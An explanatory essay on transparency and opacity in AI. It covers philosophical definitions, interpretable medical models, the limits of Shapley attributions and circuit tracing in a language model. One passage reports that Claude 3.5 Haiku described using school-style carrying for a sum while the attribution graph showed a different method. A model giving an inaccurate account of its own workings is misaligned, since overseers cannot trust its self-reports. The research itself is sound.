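# Why transparency became a central concern about AI, and what it asks of systems and their users

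## What opacity is, and how machine learning made transparency a public demand

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) is the extent to which a person can find out how a system reaches its results and how good those results are. Opacity is the lack of transparency. Both words came to computing from elsewhere, as people had long asked for transparency from governments and companies that made decisions in private. They became common in discussions of AI because the way people make software changed. For decades, programmers wrote the rules that a program followed. In machine learning, the method behind most AI today, programmers write a procedure that derives the rules from examples, and the resulting rules often mean nothing to a human reader.

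### One loan, two kinds of program

Suppose a bank must decide whether to lend someone 10,000 euros. The information it enters into its computer about the applicant (income, debts, missed payments, years in their current job) is the *input*. The computer's result, here "approve" or "reject", is the *output*.

A programmer can write the rules that turn an input into an output. A lending program might reject anyone who missed two payments in the past year or whose monthly repayments exceed 40% of income, and approve everyone else. A real program might have thousands of lines, but a person wrote each one for a reason, and an employee with the code can find the line that produced a given rejection. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, describes such systems as in a sense transparent by design. They contain only what their programmers could think up, which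 also limits what they can do. A customer may not understand the code, but someone else could in principle explain it.

Machine learning reverses the procedure. The bank collects records of past loans, including whether each customer repaid, and picks a *model*, a mathematical formula that turns inputs into an output using adjustable numbers called *weights*. A training procedure goes through the records and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the formula's outputs match what happened to the loans as closely as possible. Nobody at the bank chooses the weights. The bank then runs new applications through the formula with the trained weights.

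Some models are small enough to read. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, uses the example of the perceptron, a design from 1958 that gives one of two answers:

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each *x* is a fact about the applicant (1 for yes, 0 for no), each *w* is the weight on that fact, *θ* is a threshold, and an output of 1 means "approve". If "missed a payment last year" has a weight of −5 and "owns a home" has a weight of 2, a clerk can work out the decision on paper and tell the applicant what counted against them.

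A *neural network* connects many such units, so that the outputs of some become the inputs of others. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller 2025) describes the usual arrangement as an input layer, an output layer and one or more hidden layers between them. A network with more than one hidden layer counts as "deep". A unit in a hidden layer need not correspond to anything a banker has a word for. An engineer can in principle print out every weight and follow a single application through every multiplication in the network. As Creel points out, this would still not show why the network gave the right answer, or how much each unit contributed to it.

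### Opaque to whom, and when

Whether the bank's network is opaque depends on who is examining it and when, according to the definition that later writers often return to. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, every epistemically relevant element of it. An element is epistemically relevant, roughly, if it matters to knowing whether and why the result is right. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to ever know all those elements.

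The hand-written lending rules are opaque to an applicant until the bank sends a copy and the applicant reads it. They were never opaque to the programmer. The trained network, with millions of weights, is opaque to the applicant, the loan officer and the engineer alike, and a week of study will not change that for any of them. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, whose computations are too fast and too complex for any group of people to reproduce in practice, but the point applies here too.

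Creel argues that size, rather than speed, makes large programs opaque, since checking every step could take longer than a lifetime. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer happens too fast for anyone to follow, yet a programmer can understand it afterward from the code and the logs.

In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) finds a harder problem in the phrase "epistemically relevant elements", because Humphreys does not say how finely to divide the process. If we divide the loan decision into a few large steps (read the application, compute a score, compare it with the threshold), the loan officer knows them all, so the network is not opaque. If we divide it into single multiplications, nobody knows them all, but it is doubtful whether each multiplication is relevant to anything. Durán and Formanek had tried to repair the definition in 2018, and on Beisbart's reading their version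 makes a process opaque when people cannot check its correctness by hand. That suits simulations better than loans, because few rejected applicants suspect that the bank's computer made an arithmetic error.

Beisbart prefers to call a method more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise. His emphasis is on "why", and Müller specifies what kind of explanation is needed. Someone whose credit card application is rejected wants reasons that would justify the rejection, not just a list of its causes.

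For AI, it makes sense to keep Humphreys's reference to a particular person and add what that person has to do. A system is opaque to someone who does not know, or cannot know, what they need to know about how it reaches its results. An applicant needs to know enough to correct a mistake or object, while an engineer needs to know enough to find a fault. Beisbart warns against tying opacity to people's interests, because a process would then stop being opaque to anyone who did not care about it. Defining opacity by what people need to know largely avoids this problem, because an applicant who does not care about a rejection would still need the reasons to challenge it.

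### Three sources and their remedies

If the bank rejects the applicant, who then asks why, it may fail to give a useful answer for different reasons. The researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three of them in 2016, and *The Tyranny of Data?* (Lepri, Staiano and colleagues, 2016) matched each with a remedy.

The bank may also keep its method secret on purpose, which better software cannot fix. Lepri and colleagues suggest laws that push decision-makers towards open-source systems, but admit that companies and governments have clear interests in resisting this. Defenders of secrecy usually argue that the method is a trade secret and that applicants who knew it would game it. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) say regulators should not accept either argument without scrutiny. They define gaming as strategic behaviour that wins someone an approval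 they do not merit, so an applicant who pays off a debt after learning that debts count is not gaming the system. They grant that real gaming makes a score less informative and that exposing trade secrets can reduce innovation. They propose disclosure in stages. A bank can publish its error rates without revealing how the model works, and if the errors fall much more heavily on some groups than on others, the bank should have to explain the pattern or disclose more.

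Even if the bank publishes everything, the applicant may still not understand it, because reading code is a specialist skill. Burrell called this technical illiteracy. Lepri and colleagues propose teaching computational thinking more widely and having independent experts advise the people a decision affects. Such an adviser could read the hand-written lending rules and answer the applicant in one sentence.

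The same adviser is stuck if the bank has used a large network. The learned model's scale and form prevent anyone from putting its route from input to output into terms people can reason with, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls "cognitive mismatch". *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) also describes people who could understand a machine in principle but cannot in practice, because it has too many weights and connections to examine. Lepri and colleagues recommend models that people can interpret, even though they may be less accurate, which for the bank would mean going back to something closer to the perceptron.

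A remedy for one source of opacity does little for another. A law that compels the bank to publish its network gives the applicant a file of several million numbers. Even a readable model explains nothing to people outside the bank if the bank keeps it secret. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that designers can ease the problems of skill and scale by equipping a system to give explanations, but that secrecy can be hard to overcome, and in some cases people may not want to overcome it.

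Real systems often combine these sources of opacity, so an organisation can blame whichever one suits it. Cofone and Strandburg hold that people often overstate technical opacity, because even when nobody understands a network, a bank can still disclose the characteristics of the training data and the main design choices, for example. That seems right, and it means the bank can't use "nobody understands it" as an excuse for saying nothing, although such disclosures would not tell this applicant why the bank turned them down.

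### What a specialist can still fail to know

Creel asks what can stay hidden even from capable people with full access to a system, and distinguishes three levels of transparency. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened on one particular occasion, with the hardware and data used.

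Knowing how a system works at one level does not mean knowing how it works at the others. An engineer can trace how a small neural network's code operates and still lack functional transparency, because the learned rule remains obscure. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, knew which function they wanted to compute, but they discovered coding errors only when they compared the results from two standard software packages. Even a careful reader of the code can miss faults that occur in a single run. For example, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the measurements.

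Run-level problems at banks are more ordinary. If a credit file confuses two customers with the same name, the bank can wrongly reject one of them even though its algorithm and code are sound. Lepri and colleagues report that simple mistakes in background checks, such as misidentification, have damaged the job and housing prospects of hundreds of thousands of people without their knowledge. These people need to see the data, because an account of the algorithm would not reveal the error.

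Machine learning complicates the functional level because it involves two algorithms, the one that does the training and the rule that training produces. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that the course of training is hard to understand too, even though engineers write the training algorithm. It traces this *learning opacity* to properties that also limit scientists' grasp of complex systems in nature. Small differences at the start can grow into large ones, the process feeds back on itself, and its behaviour depends on context.

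Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks the knowledge. In *shallow* opacity, an applicant does not know why a bank refused them, but the bank knows or could find out, and its silence is an exercise of power. In *standard* or "black box" opacity, which comes from the use of machine learning, the experts do not know either. In *deep* opacity, nobody could know, even under ideal conditions. Müller's examples of deep opacity concern data. A bank with years of payment records cannot know what the records could reveal about its customers, because that depends on methods that nobody has invented yet and on other data sets that someone may later combine with them. A customer who agrees to the use of the records therefore cannot give informed consent.

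The grades of opacity do not quite form a single scale. Müller's account of standard opacity already includes things that experts cannot find out after research. Deep opacity differs in leaving unanswered what else the data might show, rather than how the system produced this result. For a rejected applicant, the difference between shallow and standard opacity matters most, because it determines whether anyone at the bank could explain the decision if they had to.

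### Workings, outputs, and tools that disappear

All of these distinctions except Müller's deep opacity concern *transparency of workings*, which is how far a person can learn what happens inside a system between input and output. *Transparency of outputs* is how far a person can tell what a result means, how certain it is, how to check it and where it came from. A system can have one without the other. If the bank's software printed "reject" along with the share of past applicants with the same score who repaid, and the records behind that figure, the loan officer could weigh and check the result without knowing what happens inside the network. Conversely, an engineer who could see every weight might not know whether a score of 0.62 is a probability. Philosophers of technology also use "transparency" for what Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, call *transparency-in-use*,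 when a skilled user attends to the task and stops noticing the tool. The philosopher Michael Wheeler has observed that a device can have transparency of workings without transparency-in-use, or the reverse. The two aims conflict. A loan officer who has used the score every day for two years and no longer thinks about where it comes from has a high degree of transparency-in-use, but may be the least likely person in the branch to question a result.

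### Why the demand came when it did

Walmsley attributes the calls for transparency to three developments that came together. One is machine learning, for the reason the loan example shows, and another is big data. Hardware became fast enough, and users of social media and search engines supplied enough free data, for developers to train models on datasets too large for any person to take in. This changed the evidence that lenders use. They used to rely mainly on an applicant's financial history, but by 2016, as Lepri and colleagues recount, new companies were assessing risk from mobile phone, social media and browsing data, which could open credit to people without such a history. Some credit card companies had also lowered a customer's limit because other people who shopped at the same place had repaid badly, a reason few customers would guess.

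Walmsley also points to a growing reliance on algorithms, and even trust in them. In experiments by Jennifer Logg and colleagues, people making judgments (an estimate about an image, the popularity of songs, the chance of romantic attraction between two people) followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm. Earlier research had found the reverse. The experiments are weak evidence of a historical trend. The tasks had little at stake, and a loan applicant does not get to choose who or what assesses the application. The use of algorithms for hiring, credit and parole, which Walmsley also stresses, explains the demand for transparency better than trust in algorithms does. People are content not to understand a technology as long as it works and nothing of ethical, political or commercial importance depends on the hidden part, which is true of film recommendations but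 not of parole decisions.

Journalists also reported failures. They found racial disparities in COMPAS, a score that several US states use to predict reoffending. In 2018 it emerged that Amazon had built a tool to shortlist job applicants and had trained it on the CVs of past applicants and employees, most of them men. The tool marked down CVs with words relating to women, and Amazon scrapped it. This case does not clearly support demands to see how AI systems work internally. Walmsley remarks that the tool was not particularly opaque, since anyone who looked at the training data could fairly easily see what had gone wrong. Cofone and Strandburg open with the same case but treat it as a lesson about deliberate opacity, which fits the facts better.

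Organisations were meanwhile writing down principles for AI in large numbers. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents with ethical principles or guidelines, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Transparency was the most common principle:

| Principle | Documents, out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
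| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |

The documents that called for transparency agreed more on the word than on a policy. The researchers had grouped explainability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and several related terms under "transparency". Depending on the document, organisations were to disclose source code, the uses of data, the system's limitations, who was responsible, or the money invested. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits, while the private sector proposed most of the technical solutions. The sample was also geographically lopsided, with the United States and the United Kingdom together accounting for 34 of the documents and no African or South American country represented in its own right.

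Other surveys had similar results. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) found transparency or openness in 15 of the guidelines it compared, and certification of AI products, a far more concrete commitment, in 4. A review for the Council of Europe (2020) extended the count to 116 documents. It found growing agreement on transparency but sharp disagreement over how to put it into practice. No principle appeared in all the documents.

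One text in Jobin and colleagues' collection was the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group presented on 8 April 2019 after receiving more than 500 comments on its draft. The group made transparency one of seven key requirements, under which organisations should keep data and systems traceable, explain decisions in a way that suits the person concerned, tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and inform them of its capabilities and limitations. Andrada and colleagues complain that the group never defines transparency. The list does mix different things. Traceability and explanation mostly concern how a system works, a statement of limitations helps a person judge outputs, and an organisation can meet the demand for notice with a line of text on a screen.

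### From scoring systems to general-purpose models

Most of this discussion concerned models with a single task, such as scoring borrowers, which an organisation applies to people who never operate them. Since 2023 attention has moved to general-purpose models, especially large language models, which produce text in reply to almost any request and which the public uses directly. Cofone and Strandburg now count these generative systems as algorithmic decision-making, along with "agentic" systems that carry out a series of decisions on someone's behalf.

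Both the bank and its customer may now use such a model, and opacity affects them differently. A customer who asks a chatbot whether to take the loan must judge whether the advice is good, and is not the subject of anyone's decision, so they most need transparency of outputs. A bank that uses a language model to read applications and draft recommendations is usually only the *deployer*, the organisation that puts a system to use. Another company, the *developer*, trained it. The bank may then know as little about the training data as the applicant does, because the developer practises the deliberate secrecy Burrell describes, and neither the bank nor the applicant can do much about it.

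Researchers now measure how much AI developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) gives scores out of 100 to the makers of foundation models, large models on which others build products. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The average also moves when the companies or the questions change from year to year, so the drop alone does not prove that any given company became more secretive. Companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but they are less open about their methods and about how far the test questions overlap with the training data. A bank that wants to rely on a model's test results would need to know about that overlap, because a model trained on the test questions can score well on them and still be poor at assessing loans.

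## What can be seen of a system's workings

A bank or a hospital can learn from a developer's disclosures what data went into a model and how well the model did on tests, but not how the model gets from one person's details to a result. To see this, it can use an *interpretable model*, which is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Or it can keep a complex model and use a separate method to produce a *post-hoc explanation* of each result. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* also try to identify the computations inside a neural network.

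### A readable model and its mistake about asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project across several institutions that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The aim was for hospitals to admit those patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. Another method produced rules that people could read, and one of the rules was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

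The rule fit the records. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But the rule was a dangerous guide to admission, because a hospital that followed it would send home patients whom hospital care had been saving.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same records. They knew ways to repair it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need repair. If pregnant women also received more intensive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project instead used readable models such as logistic regression, which gives each fact about the patient a weight. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but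 the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the old data sets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They used a more flexible kind of readable model:

$$\text{risk score} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here *β₀* is a starting score, the same for everyone. Each *f<sub>j</sub>* is a curve that shows how many points one fact, such as age, adds or subtracts. Each *f<sub>ij</sub>* does the same for a pair of facts, and a doctor can view it as a coloured map. The formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−score</sup>) converts the total to a probability of death. A doctor can check every step of this calculation. For example, a starting score of about −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being over 85 adds about 0.35 and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1, so a patient with both who is otherwise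 average has a score of −0.85 and a risk of about 30%.

The new model learned the asthma pattern again, and this time anyone who looked at the asthma graph could see it. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also sloped the wrong way, probably for the same reason, and nobody in the original project had noticed. The heart rate graph had such an odd shape that the researchers checked the data and found no recorded rates between 40 and 120. Whoever entered the data had apparently treated rates in that range as normal and typed zero.

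People need to know the subject to spot errors in a readable model. The asthma graph looks wrong only to someone who knows that asthma is dangerous. The age graph has small jumps at 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not say whether these reflect retirement, a change in how doctors treat the very old, or noise. They warn against reading the graphs as showing causes, since retraining the model with a related fact added or removed can change a curve. A doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, but the records cannot show by how much, because hospitals cannot ethically withhold care from asthmatics to find out.

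Whether the pattern is a mistake depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) later pointed out that the unrepaired model works well for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die given the care they usually get. The model needs the repair only when a hospital uses it to decide whom to treat.

### Whether readability costs accuracy

The pneumonia case supports a broader argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). Rudin calls a model a "black box" if it is secret or too complicated to understand. She argues that people making decisions about health or liberty should build a model that needs no separate explanation, rather than use a black box and try to explain it afterwards.

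COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, does not account for the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. With a readable model, they could see that it was missing. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If the people who enter them get 1% wrong, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. But a company would struggle to sell three rules that anyone can copy, which helps explain why courts buy products like COMPAS instead.

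Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful facts. This trade-off is the usual objection to readable models, and Lepri and colleagues accepted it even as they recommended such models. When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods they tried on a fixed data set differed by 1% at most. The team gained far more by reading the results, finding faults in the data and trying again, which is easier with a readable model.

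Caruana and colleagues' results on two hospital tasks are consistent with this. Accuracy below is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who died (or returned to hospital within 30 days) than for a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Model | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths | Hospital readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
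| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The best readable model came first on one task and effectively tied for first on the other. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so they would score about the same as the additive model.

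The choice of readable model mattered. On another of the project's pneumonia data sets, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, a large loss for a hospital to accept. The additive model did better than logistic regression partly because it could fit its own curves to the data. When the researchers restricted it to age brackets and other ranges that medical experts had chosen, its score fell by about 0.01. So the evidence favours Rudin on tables of data, provided that someone puts real work into the readable model. A lender or court that prefers a black box should have to show that it tried to build a good readable model.

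The argument is weaker elsewhere. Rudin accepts that deep learning greatly improved image recognition, but thinks designers can build some readability into those models without losing accuracy. Even a readable type of model can become opaque when it is large. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, gives the example of a decision tree, a set of nested if-else questions. A small one is easy to follow, but nobody could follow one with a million questions. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues show a doctor only the terms that matter most for a given patient. No readable model does the same job as a language model with billions of weights.

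### Sharing out the credit for a result

Organisations that keep a complex model often turn to post-hoc explanations. Rudin objects that these cannot be fully *faithful*, meaning that they cannot always show what produced the result. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be a simpler copy of it, and the organisation could use that copy instead. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong for a tenth of the people it covers.

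An explanation can predict a system's outputs well and still be wrong about how the system works. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. As Rudin points out, age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that uses race can closely match scores calculated without it. The racial disparities in the scores may still be real and unjust, but ProPublica could not determine their source from the formula.

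Image recognition has a similar problem. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of a picture that most affected a network's answer. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one with the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical. The maps show which parts of the picture the network used, but not how it used them.

For tables of data, a popular method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. The players are now the inputs, and the winnings are the model's score. The credit for input *i* is

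$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the score when the model has only the inputs in *S*. The formula gives the average change in the score when *i* is added, across every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time. Since a model cannot run with inputs missing, SHAP fills the gaps with values from a *baseline*, usually other people in the training data, and averages the results.

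Suppose that a bank's model uses two facts about an applicant, a high income (A) and an existing mortgage (B). The score is 50 with neither, 70 with A alone, 40 with B alone and 80 with both. The mortgage counts against someone with a low income but in favour of someone with a high one. For an applicant who has both:

| Order | Change when A arrives | Change when B arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 50 → 70: +20 | 70 → 80: +10 |
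| B, then A | 40 → 80: +40 | 50 → 40: −10 |
| **Average** | **+30** | **0** |

The credits add up to 30, the difference between this applicant's score of 80 and the starting score of 50. The mortgage gets zero credit, although it changes the score by 10 points in either order. An applicant who took the zero to mean that the mortgage makes no difference, and paid it off, would drop from 80 to 70.

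*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The paper's theorems cover every method that is *complete* (the credits add up to the difference between the model's score for an input and the average baseline score) and *linear* (if the inputs act separately, each gets the credit it would get alone). These methods include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which is common for neural networks.

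Suppose a model's only input is income, an applicant on €40,000 scores 60, and the average applicant scores 50. Completeness then requires the credit for income to be 10, whether the score rises or falls with income around €40,000, as long as the average stays the same. The applicant wants to know what would happen at €42,000, but can't learn this from the credit, because it depends on the scores of people who may earn far more or far less.

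Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens for any kind of model flexible enough to bend this way, including ordinary neural networks. Someone might use only the credits to decide whether raising an input would raise the score. If their method is right at least 90% of the time about every model where it would, then it is right at most about 10% of the time about some model where it would not. A coin weighted to answer "yes" 90% of the time would match that accuracy without using the credits at all.

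The worst case may not be typical, so the researchers also tested the methods on small neural networks trained on five tables of data, one about credit approval, and three sets of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing when used to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour close to the case in question, such as LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method beat guessing by much on the images. The theorems do not apply to models that simply add up weighted inputs. SHAP gives the right answer for these models, but they are also the ones people least need it to understand.

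*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each input's contribution separately can fail, even in a simple function with just one group of correlated inputs. It proposes scoring whole groups instead, so that income and rent, for example, would share one score.

Shapley credits are still a valid and consistent way to divide up the difference between one score and the average, but they do not tell a rejected applicant what to change, which is what the applicant is likely to ask. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend settling on the question first, then testing the model directly by changing the inputs many times and recording the results. *Counterfactual explanations* are based on the same idea. This method is reliable but can be slow. In their example, finding out whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten inputs takes roughly 20,000 runs for a success rate above 90%. That many runs of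 a bank's scoring model take little computation, but a rejected applicant cannot run the test without access to the model.

### Following a sum through a language model

Mechanistic interpretability examines the inside of the model, which the previous methods all treat as closed. In a language model, a single neuron, the obvious unit to study first, usually responds to many unrelated things. Researchers think this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several of them.

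In March 2025, a team at the AI company Anthropic published a way round this in two papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers move information from one token to another, and its other layers process the information at each token. The researchers trained a second network to reproduce the output of these processing layers from a large set of new units, 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a penalty for using many at once. They call these units *features*, a word that in work on attribution means an input to the model, such as income. Only about a hundred features are active at each token, and many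 respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "digital" or a number that ends in 6. The researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

For a given prompt, the researchers then draw an *attribution graph*. Its points are the active features, the tokens of the prompt and the possible outputs, and its lines show how strongly each point pushes another up or down. Extra points stand for what the substitute network failed to reproduce. A short prompt can produce millions of lines. Software removes the weakest, which typically cuts the number of points tenfold and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explained. Hundreds of points remain, and the researchers group them by hand.

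Their graph for "36+59=" shows the model computing the answer along separate paths at the same time. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates one for "the sum is near 92". Another path handles only the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair, which activates "the sum ends in 5". The model combines these results and answers 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it did the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school, but the graph does not show it using that method.

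The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Like a perceptron, each feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. A single feature that detected every sum equal to 5 in one step would have to be active for both 1+4 and 2+3. But together those two sums contain the same numbers as 1+3 and 2+4, so at least one of these wrong sums would activate it as well. The model therefore needs an intermediate step that recognises particular pairs.

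A graph describes the substitute network, so the researchers checked it against the real one, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by suppressing groups of features and observing the output. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model output 98 with high confidence. That number has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9+9, so the estimate of size had remained intact, as the graph predicted. With "ends in 9" suppressed, the same reasoning would suggest 92, but the model output 91, and Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading too much into the exact numbers.

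The same feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication, 1995. The journal's volumes count up from about 1959, so the year is another sum of a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9. When the researchers swapped the feature for the one that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Studying only the model's inputs and outputs would probably not have revealed that it uses the same feature for arithmetic and citations.

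### How much of a model researchers can explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are the successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also doesn't explain the attention layers, so it can trace information from one word to another but doesn't show why the model moved it.

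Other percentages in this research measure how closely the substitute network imitates the original model, not how much of the model has been explained. On a smaller test model, the substitute picked the same next token as the original for 50% of a sample of prompts. The interpretability company Goodfire repeated the method and reached 59%, as it reports in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*. A substitute that imitates the original well can still work differently inside. Researchers have no agreed figure for the share of a model's computation that they can explain, or an agreed way to calculate one.

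Work in 2026 has made the method faster and spread it to more models. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in two steps, first Texas and then Austin. *ADAG* (2026) reports very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from another company. It also describes software that groups and labels the features without human help. Automation matters because reading graphs by hand takes hours per prompt, and a model in use answers far more prompts than people could study.

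Progress on the strongest models is harder to find. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), most detailed analyses still concern small models or narrow tasks, and there is a wide gap between explaining one behaviour of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, and explaining planning or deception in a leading system. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, find that methods for explaining models have lagged behind what the models can do, and warn that the gap may widen. They also list false confidence from a partial or mistaken account among the risks of the research itself. The Anthropic team had similarly said that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only slight evidence that the model was safe, since the method could easily have missed the problem.

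The most useful figure is therefore still the success rate of a quarter of prompts on a small model. That is a real achievement, since a few years earlier nobody could have traced such a sum in a commercial language model. But it is far too low for anyone to promise a doctor or a judge an explanation of a particular answer.

### Who can use each view

Because opacity depends on what a person needs to know, no single view of a system's workings suits everyone. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, give the example of a biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease. A simple decision tree is readable, but it may be as useless to the biologist as a neural network, because neither shows the mechanism in the body.

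The readable pneumonia model suits a hospital best because staff can inspect it before using it, and a doctor can see which facts raised a particular patient's risk. In the readmission study, one patient had a predicted risk of 93%, mainly because of 40 past hospital stays, 19 of them in the previous year. The patient could also understand this explanation and object if the number was wrong.

Shapley credits suit a developer who wants a rough idea of what a model relies on and can follow up by changing the inputs. They are riskier in a letter to a rejected applicant, who will probably take them as advice.

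Attribution graphs are suited only to some researchers. *circuit-tracer*, a free program for drawing them, works only on models for which someone has already trained the substitute features. It also needs access to the model's internals, which a bank or hospital that rents a model over the internet does not normally have. The graphs also take skill to read. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and get the overall picture in one to two hours, but needs more time to check the findings.

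In one of their own examples, the researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked the model which other symptom to ask about. It answered "visual disturbances". The graph showed features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the prompt never mentioned it. The pregnancy and the blood pressure had activated these features most strongly. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which fits the gallbladder and bile duct problems it had also represented.

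A summary of this graph might help a doctor, since it resembles the way doctors rule out diagnoses, but only experiments with doctors could show whether it improves their decisions. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the case is a textbook one and that nobody should rely on such tools in place of medical expertise. The graph would be almost useless to the woman in the example, who would want to know whether she has preeclampsia, how sure anyone can be, and which test would settle it.

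## Whether an output can be understood, checked and traced

Suppose a pregnant woman with high blood pressure gets the answer "possible preeclampsia". The answer is more transparent to her the better she can tell what it means, how certain it is, how to check it and where it came from. It could be a diagnosis or only a reason to run tests. To judge its certainty, she might want to know how many women with her symptoms turn out to have the condition. A doctor can check it by ordering urine and blood tests the same day. It could have come from a doctor, a medical guideline, or a chatbot with no particular source. None of these questions requires anyone to look inside the model.

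The table gives an example of each combination of workings and outputs:

| | Output is easy to interpret and check | Output is hard to interpret or check |
|---|---|---|
| **Workings are open** | A hand-written lending rule rejects an applicant for two missed payments, which the applicant can compare with their bank statements | A simple formula gives a researcher an "h-index" of 20 |
| **Workings are hidden** | An AI system's unexplained search finds a counterexample that anyone can check with some algebra | A neural network gives a job applicant a score of 0.62 |

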